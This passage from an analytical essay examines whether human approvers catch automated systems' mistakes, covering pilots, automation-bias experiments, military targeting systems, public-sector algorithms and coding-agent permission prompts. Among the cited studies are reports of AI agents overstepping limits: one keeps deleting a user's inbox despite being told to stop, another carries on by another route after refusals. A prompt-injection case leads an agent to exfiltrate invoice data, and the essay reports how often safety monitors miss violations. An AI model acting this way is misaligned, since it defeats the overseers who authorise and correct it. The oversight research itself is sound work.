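Retreat isn't always safe either. A vehicle that can't continue tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes from a safe state. The remaining risk may still be unacceptable, as it might be for a car parked beside a fast road. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels and can pull it back when software predicts failure. In tests outside the computer simulation, the predicted risk also rose during successful runs, so the robot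 might withdraw unnecessarily. The study did not establish that automatic withdrawal is safe.

The right default can therefore change during a single task. A taxi can wait before it enters an intersection, but once inside, it should clear the intersection before waiting. Designers have to choose the default for each stage in advance, and state in the request what the system will do if the approver doesn't answer.

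#### Control before the request

Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the Reaper's operator had meaningful human control. Developers set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and planners decided whether to use it in that area. Trabucco wants people to build control into all these stages, but does not claim that control lies in any one of them or that together they guarantee it. Trabucco also argues that requiring a positive human action for each attack gives up the main advantage of autonomy.

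The scenario supports the point about earlier stages. Long before the flight, someone decided that the drone could fire without an answer, or failed to rule it out, and the operator couldn't correct that in fifteen seconds. The scenario gives less support to the complaint about positive action, because the developers' most obvious improvement would have been to require a yes before the drone fired.

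### A poor request rewritten

The river authority's survey drone has spotted a man on the roof of a car in floodwater, outside the drone's permitted area. Its software might send the survey manager the request on the left. The request in the middle gives the manager a better chance of answering well.

| Poor request | Better request | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "Flight plan deviation" | "Leave the survey area and hover above a car in floodwater to guide a rescue boat." | Describes the act |
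| "Object detected: 0.80" | "Photo from 10.15. 80% likely to be a person on the roof, 20% likely not to be. The software cannot tell whether they need help." | Shows the evidence and the uncertainty |
| No line | "Your authorisation does not cover this. The car is 100 metres outside the area, and the drone would film the person." | Shows what has changed |
| No line | "The survey would stop with 600 metres of embankment unchecked." | Shows the cost |
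| No line | "Alternative: send the photo and location to the fire service and continue the survey." | Offers another choice |
| "Allow this action?" | "Approve this hover until 10.45, or until the battery falls to 30%?" | Limits the yes and gives it an expiry |
| "ALLOW" and "More options" | "Approve", "Refuse" and "Change limits", in buttons of equal size | Makes refusal as easy as agreement |
| "Continuing in 30 seconds" | "If you do not answer by 10.18, the drone will stay in its area and ask the duty officer." | Replaces a veto arrangement with a real request |

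The better request takes well under a minute to read, which leaves the manager time to study the photo. It also reveals a gap in the original authorisation. Alerting the fire service may save a life and does little harm if the software is wrong, so the manager could have authorised it in advance. The drone would then need permission only to leave its area and film the man, and help could already be on its way.

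## What approvers do in aircraft, weapons and public offices

A clear request helps only if the person who receives it notices when the proposal is bad. Researchers have tested whether airline pilots, students, army cadets and social workers notice, and reports from several wars provide less controlled evidence.

### Pilots who agreed to the wrong plan

Aviation researchers call it "management by consent" when an automated system proposes goals and actions but needs the operator's agreement to carry them out. This is level 5 on Sheridan's scale, as is a re-consent request. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents each. Air traffic control sent a series of clearances (instructions about route, altitude or speed). The aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry them out, and the pilots could reject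 the proposal or intervene. Each descent contained a different conflict that a careful pilot had reason to stop.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, something is wrong with the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in an undesirable way.

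The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the machine go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check whether the computer did what they asked, and it did.

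In a simulator study Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to spot an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A log of which evidence an approver opened therefore doesn't establish that they understood it.

Time pressure made the pilots worse at detecting conflicts. Olson cites research showing that people in a hurry use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. The crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, were under similar pressure in 1995 after they accepted an unexpected straight-in approach. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to another beacon nearly 100 miles away in the opposite direction. They took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft had turned around, and it crashed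 into a mountain. The crew had entered the instruction themselves, so they weren't approving a machine's proposal. But the computer had no way to detect that a turn away from the destination was unusual, so it didn't flag the instruction.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind this research, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to pilots missing conflicts. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had less idea of what it would normally do. Whatever the reason, the finding is a reason not to rely on telling approvers to be suspicious.

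Real approvers could do worse than these pilots. Every descent contained a conflict, so the pilots had more reason to be alert than on an ordinary flight, where the automation is usually right. But approvers could also do better if designers improved the automation's feedback, since Olson and Sarter partly blame poor feedback for the pilots' performance.

### Automation bias in experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a classic experiment on automation bias. It compared people who flew a simple simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students steered the aircraft while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events.

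Half of the students had the computer's help. It failed to announce 6 of the events and gave wrong instructions at 6 others. The researchers had told the students that the computer could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average result per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
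| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | No instructions given |
| All events handled correctly, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The computer still improved their overall performance. They handled about 11 more ordinary events correctly, but made about 6 more mistakes at the 12 events where it failed. On these figures, the computer is worth having unless a mistake at one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake at an ordinary one. The ratio could easily be higher for a weapon or a medical system, because a rare failure may kill someone while an ordinary mistake only causes a delay.

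Students who felt they could leave responsibility for watching the map and gauges to the computer made more mistakes of both kinds. An approver may similarly assume that the software has already checked a proposal, while the software's engineers assume that the approver will check it. Professionals might do better than these students, who were earning course credit with no lives at stake and had to give much of their attention to steering.

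Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

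Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

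The curve measures how readily people followed advice, including good advice, so it doesn't measure how often they made mistakes by following it. The survey also included few experts, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did separate good advice from bad. The researchers repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye, and only cases where the algorithm's answer differed from the participant's first answer.

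| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, as a share of all disagreements | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, as a share of all disagreements | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the other group to follow bad advice, but both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. If approvers behave like this, they will block many sound proposals. However, some participants may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves rather than because they distrusted the algorithm.

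The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the source of advice as thoroughly tested rather than still in testing. The description made little difference to the comparable members of the public. Information about testing can therefore help approvers decide how much to rely on a system, but only if they take it into account.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, and they took the survey three years after the other participants, when people had more experience with AI. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but other differences may remain.

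In both surveys, the advice was wrong much more often than advice from a system in use should be. The results are probably too optimistic, because people are more likely to trust a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An approver who catches 60% of mistakes when the system makes many may therefore catch a smaller share once the system improves.

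### Approving targets in war

Two accidents in the Iraq War of 2003 show how a crew can fail to catch a machine's mistake. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people in all. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft also did not answer an electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

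Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a complicated series of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had several times as long to decide as the participants in the survey experiments, but extra time is of limited use when both available checks support the same wrong answer.

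Rejecting the machine's output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

A more recent and more disputed case is Lavender, a system that Israel's army reportedly used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a passage from journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, in which one source said the staff who approved targets were often only a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

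According to sources cited by Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested that it was 90% accurate. If the system marks 1,000 people at that accuracy, 100 of them are not militants. An approver who checks only whether each target is male can catch only the women among those 100. If all 100 are men, even a careful approver will catch none of the mistakes this way.

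The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts" and said analysts are ordered to verify independently that each target is acceptable under international law and the army's own restrictions.

Kahn and colleagues also think the initial reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they conclude that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, commanders made an important decision before any particular target came up. Requiring less confidence would produce more mistaken proposals, and someone reviewing a single case might not know how common those mistakes were.

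The 20-second figure is therefore not an established fact about how the army approved targets. If the checks were as brief as reported, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests the likely reasons were automation bias, tired analysts and pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets. A better approval screen might reduce automation bias, but it wouldn't relieve the pressure to approve more targets.

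The quality of the data also limits what an approver can catch. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), four digital tools that Israel's army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even a careful approver may miss these errors if they check a proposal only against the same data.

Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command made extensive use of the AI-based Maven Smart System to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. The system gave senior commanders information within minutes that had previously taken hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders could have used the time saved to consider each target for longer or to approve more targets, and the reported speed alone doesn't show which they did.

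### Officials who oversee algorithms

Many governments rely on human oversight to make their algorithms acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

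Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility when the algorithms cause harm.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular kind of decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Officials might still review individual cases, but the agency could no longer assume that their review makes the algorithm safe.

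*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave participants information about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score increased the racial disparity in participants' decisions. The same source describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Human discretion can thus preserve an algorithm's biases, but it can also reduce its influence over time.

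A large field experiment gives more reason for optimism. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied social workers who decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some of the 4,681 reports, chosen at random, teams of about five could consult an algorithm that scored the child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20. They could ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

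Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. The workers didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm, which summarised past records, helped them concentrate on other information, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have alone.

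This is good evidence that officials can use an algorithm's output without simply following it. But the workers received a score to consider alongside other evidence, while someone answering a re-consent request receives a specific proposal to accept or refuse. A proposal may discourage people from looking for alternatives in a way that a score does not.

The experiment also supports Green's demand for evidence. Grimon and Mills tested the tool with the people who would use it and measured what happened to the children. An agency that counted only how often workers disagreed with the score could have missed the improvement.

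People sometimes catch serious mistakes without any special procedure. A participant interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British public services, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The social worker read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If the error had been missed, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan. This account is secondhand and doesn't show how many errors other readers miss, but a social worker who knows the case has a good chance of noticing that kind of error.

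### What helps approvers catch mistakes

Some obvious remedies do little. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students on a shorter version of the simulated flight, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer. Neither this reminder nor a second crew member reduced the number of wrong instructions the students followed.

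Teaching people about automation bias worked better. Students who received the usual instructions followed 3.84 of the 6 wrong instructions on average. Those who were told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, who also learned about the mistakes people tend to make with automated aids and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Designers can reproduce this training, but even the third group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training also did not help students notice events that the computer failed to announce.

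The result for pairs is a reason to be cautious about adding a second approver. The European rule on two separate confirmations may still help, because Skitka's pairs worked together and the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve. A designer could have the second approver use a different source of information and judge the case before seeing the first one's answer. The child protection teams did something similar when their members looked up different records and discussed them together.

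Another option is to ask approvers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's proposal. Participants in the two aircraft-identification surveys had to do this, and in the later one they followed bad advice much less often than Skitka's students did. The tasks and participants differed too much to prove that answering first was the reason. Answering first may also make people stick to their initial answer when the machine is right. It also takes time, so it is more suitable for approving a strike than for responding to a software agent's frequent permission prompts.

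The pilots in the study were most likely to miss things the automation did beyond what they expected, which suggests that a request should list any additional changes the system will make. For the runway change, the flight computer could display "This will also delete three altitude limits" before the pilot agrees. The pilot would no longer have to remember that the computer does this or search for the missing limits.

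An organisation also has to give approvers the freedom to act on what they notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them with cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers when managers measure how many cases they process. If managers reward only speed, an approver who stops to investigate may look less productive than one who accepts everything.

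Telling people that they are accountable may not make them more careful. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make mistakes, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with. A designer can't make approvers feel accountable just by assigning them responsibility.

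The pilots in this experiment also tended to remember seeing evidence that they had expected but that had never appeared. An approver may therefore honestly report having checked something that was never on the screen. After an accident, investigators would need a record of what the screen showed.

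## What approvers do with software agents

Software agents that stop and ask before they run a command or send a message are the largest trial of re-consent requests so far. Much of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) says that permission prompts can require them to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

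### How a permission prompt works

When an agent's language model proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, the harness that carries out its actions checks for a rule that allows or forbids it. If there is none, the harness shows the user the command and waits for an answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) in March 2026.

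It matters that the harness enforces the pause, because a model can ignore an instruction but can't run a command that the harness holds back. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

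Many prompts also offer "always allow", which turns one answer into a prior authorisation, often much broader than the user intends. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is answering a customer's question about a product and wants to search the sales folder for prices. The user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory, and the harness allows it because it checks only the tool's name. Some harnesses apply such a rule only while the agent is working in one project, but the tool can still reach files outside that project.

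### What users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. As with the guard who always said yes to the patrol robot, this doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands may be harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do object to some requests. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because people may reject a plan just to get it changed.

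An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

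Adding a tester behind the automated check would have made little difference. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped just under 90% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic sells the product and had reasons to want this result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by saying yes. Some of the decline over a session may be due to which testers reached fifty prompts, since those who click quickly get there sooner. But even the early figure of 17% is very low for clearly dangerous commands, and below the roughly 22% that made asking worthwhile in the earlier invented example.

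### Why Anthropic automated most approvals

Many users had already turned off at least some approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules, such as one that permits every Python program, were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

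Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automatic mode as a middle way between these habits and manual approval. There was also a commercial reason, since an agent that doesn't have to wait for answers can work for hours on a large task. The mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. It treats actions in three ways:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead.
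- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
- A classifier, which is itself a language model, judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

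The classifier has trouble determining how far an earlier permission extends, which is the question re-consent requests are meant to settle. In a test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

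Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in the automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends manual review when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

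### Fatigue, trust or supervision

People also approve less by hand as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

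Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would mean replacing re-consent requests with supervision, in which the agent continues unless the user steps in.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. People who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were clearly paying attention to their work but may not have been watching for dangerous actions.

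The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, found signs of fatigue, trust and supervision:

- *Fatigue.* A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring".
- *Trust.* 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.
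- *Supervision.* 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. However, 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring.

These groups overlap, and a person may move between them. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver some code, said they read none of it. Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. This is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved, though people often overestimate how careful they are.

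Rising auto-approval therefore probably has several causes, and a log of approvals can't separate them. If a harness learns from past answers and turns fifty approvals into a permanent rule, it may be treating a tired user's habit as prior authorisation. The study advises against assuming that repeated approval reflects a stable preference.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee denied several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. The study recommends letting users choose between refusing one action ("don't read my password file") and ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

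### Asking again at a boundary

ConLeash, a system that Li and colleagues built in May 2026, limits what "always allow" covers in order to make it safer. It describes each action in four ways: what the agent reads or changes, where the results go, how sensitive the data are, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. An earlier permission covers a new action only if the action goes no further in any of these respects.

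In the example of the customer's question, the user could allow searches in one file or in the whole sales folder. If the user chose the folder, later searches there would go ahead without a prompt, but a search of the home directory would trigger a new one. ConLeash prompts the user again when the action itself goes beyond what the user allowed, whereas Anumati responds to changes in the circumstances of the permission.

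Users can also set rules that no later permission can override, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks where data came from, so an agent can't get around this rule by compressing a file before emailing it.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, most of whom used AI agents at least weekly. In a questionnaire beforehand, 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Each participant then did some tasks with ConLeash and others with ordinary prompts. They chose a limited form of "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited form in 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of actions through without asking because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

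These results are encouraging about convenience and the scope of permissions. They don't establish that participants made better decisions when ConLeash prompted them again, because the study mainly measured the permissions they granted and their ratings of the system. A person who uses "always allow" to get rid of prompts may choose the widest boundary available.

In a second test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and found 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash detected 278 of them, Claude Code's automatic mode stopped 6, and the ordinary "always allow" stopped none. The comparison favours ConLeash because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to decide which actions counted. Many of the actions may have been harmless. The automatic mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so when an agent deleted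 a folder in a different project from the one the user had authorised, it classed the deletion as a routine operation on local files and allowed it.

ConLeash also relies on a language model to classify each action. The classification took 4.7 seconds on average and was sometimes wrong. Some rules, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for ConLeash to enforce.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

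Limits on individual actions may not be enough, because steps that look harmless can add up to something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles a company's invoices. The user lets it send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the email tool is allowed, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

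In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues proposed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the earlier steps that led to it. Above the buttons, it shows the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The approver still has to judge whether this breaks the restriction. The information comes from a separate monitor that records what the agent did, not from the agent's own account.

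Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
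| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the information was organised. After statistical adjustment, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may not have helped. The gain in comprehension is also uncertain (5.1 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8). The evidence that the ledger saved time is somewhat better, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds faster.

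The difference between the short description and the full log is much larger. Showing approvers what the user had forbidden and what the agent had done seems to matter more than how the screen arranges that information. But at the median speeds, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 with the short description, so a designer would have to save the ledger for the actions that matter most.

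The ledger didn't help with the hardest cases, in which a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with or without it. Half of all the requests in the study were unsafe. Real approvers seldom see such a high share, so they may do worse.

The volunteers could rely on the ledger's statements, but a monitor in real use will miss some violations. When Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the monitor blocked whatever it flagged or couldn't assess, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, compared with 52 without it. The agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104. Blocking the violations that a monitor can recognise may therefore protect users better than showing them to an approver.

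### Rules instead of prompts

Approving each action becomes impractical when agents are fast. An agent that acted every five seconds would take 5,760 actions in eight hours, and someone who spent 16 seconds on each would need almost 26 hours to review them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, predicts that users will face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex. It suggests that companies use broader policies instead of asking employees to approve each tool.

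A preset policy applies the same rule all day, however many actions the agent takes. But South acknowledges that authorising flexible agents in advance conflicts with "least privilege", the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. For example, an agent gets permission to email everyone because it might need to email any one of them.

Yan tested preset policies with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group answered an approval request for every action. A second group answered requests only for actions that an automated check passed to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting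 things and reading private information.

The policies reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they protected people less. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the policy group than in the group asked to approve every action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between the policy group and the automated check was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

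People in the policy group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so the policies themselves caused little of the harm. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to review every action.

It isn't clear why the policy group said yes so often. Perhaps people who had just set the rules felt they had already taken care of safety. The result is a reason not to assume that fewer requests always mean better attention. But Yan's sessions lasted about eleven minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and fewer prompts may help more over a working day.

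People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. The policy group felt no less in control than the others, even though it stopped fewer of the unrequested actions. A designer who relies on users' sense of control could therefore choose the least protective arrangement.

"Never" rules are the part of a policy that gives firm protection, but they made up only 16 of the 140 rules people set. In the simulated day, the assistant had no need to read private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked both attempts without interfering with the tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 people in the policy group chose "ask" for that category. Their choice is understandable, because they couldn't know what the assistant would need, and the "never" rules that people did set also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient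 while still asking about new ones.

### What carries over to weapons and robots

Most software mistakes are easier to undo than a strike. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A programmer can therefore reasonably let an agent work and check the result afterwards. Checking afterwards is no use to someone who approves a strike, so experienced programmers' preference for this kind of supervision is not a good argument for supervising weapons the same way. Robots' mistakes fall in between, since a security firm can repair a damaged door but cannot always undo an injury.

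Higher stakes may make approvers more careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An officer who knows that people may die could well refuse more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous proposals, so that figure is not a sound basis for predicting what officers would do. The decline over a long series of prompts is more likely to apply to officers too, particularly where commanders want many targets approved quickly.

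Approvers often have less time outside office work. A coding agent can usually wait for its user, but the Reaper operator in Trabucco's example had 15 seconds, and the median decision with the ledger took 33 seconds. An army might still use something like the ledger while planning a mission, when staff have time to trace how a target got onto the list.

Armed forces can also train and test their approvers, while most software users get no training in answering prompts. Military education may be one reason the West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did. Experience alone is not a substitute for training, since experienced Claude Code users are more likely to turn off manual approval.

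The problems with scope and with accumulated steps don't depend on anyone's psychology, so they apply to weapons and robots too. A commander who lets a drone "use its camera" may have a bridge in mind, but the same permission would let it film a family's courtyard. The patrol robot might have permission to enter an office, photograph a water leak and send its photos to an outside repair company. If a tenant's medical letters are lying on the wet desk, those permitted steps together send pictures of the letters to strangers. A guard who sees only "Send 12 photos to the repair company?" can't tell that there is any reason to refuse.

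## Testing control in use and tracing responsibility for failures

When a guard approves "Send 12 photos to the repair company?", the log entry is the same whether or not they looked at the photos. To find out whether the guard has control, an assessor therefore has to examine how the firm set up the robot and test what the guard does when a request is wrong.

### Questions about the arrangement

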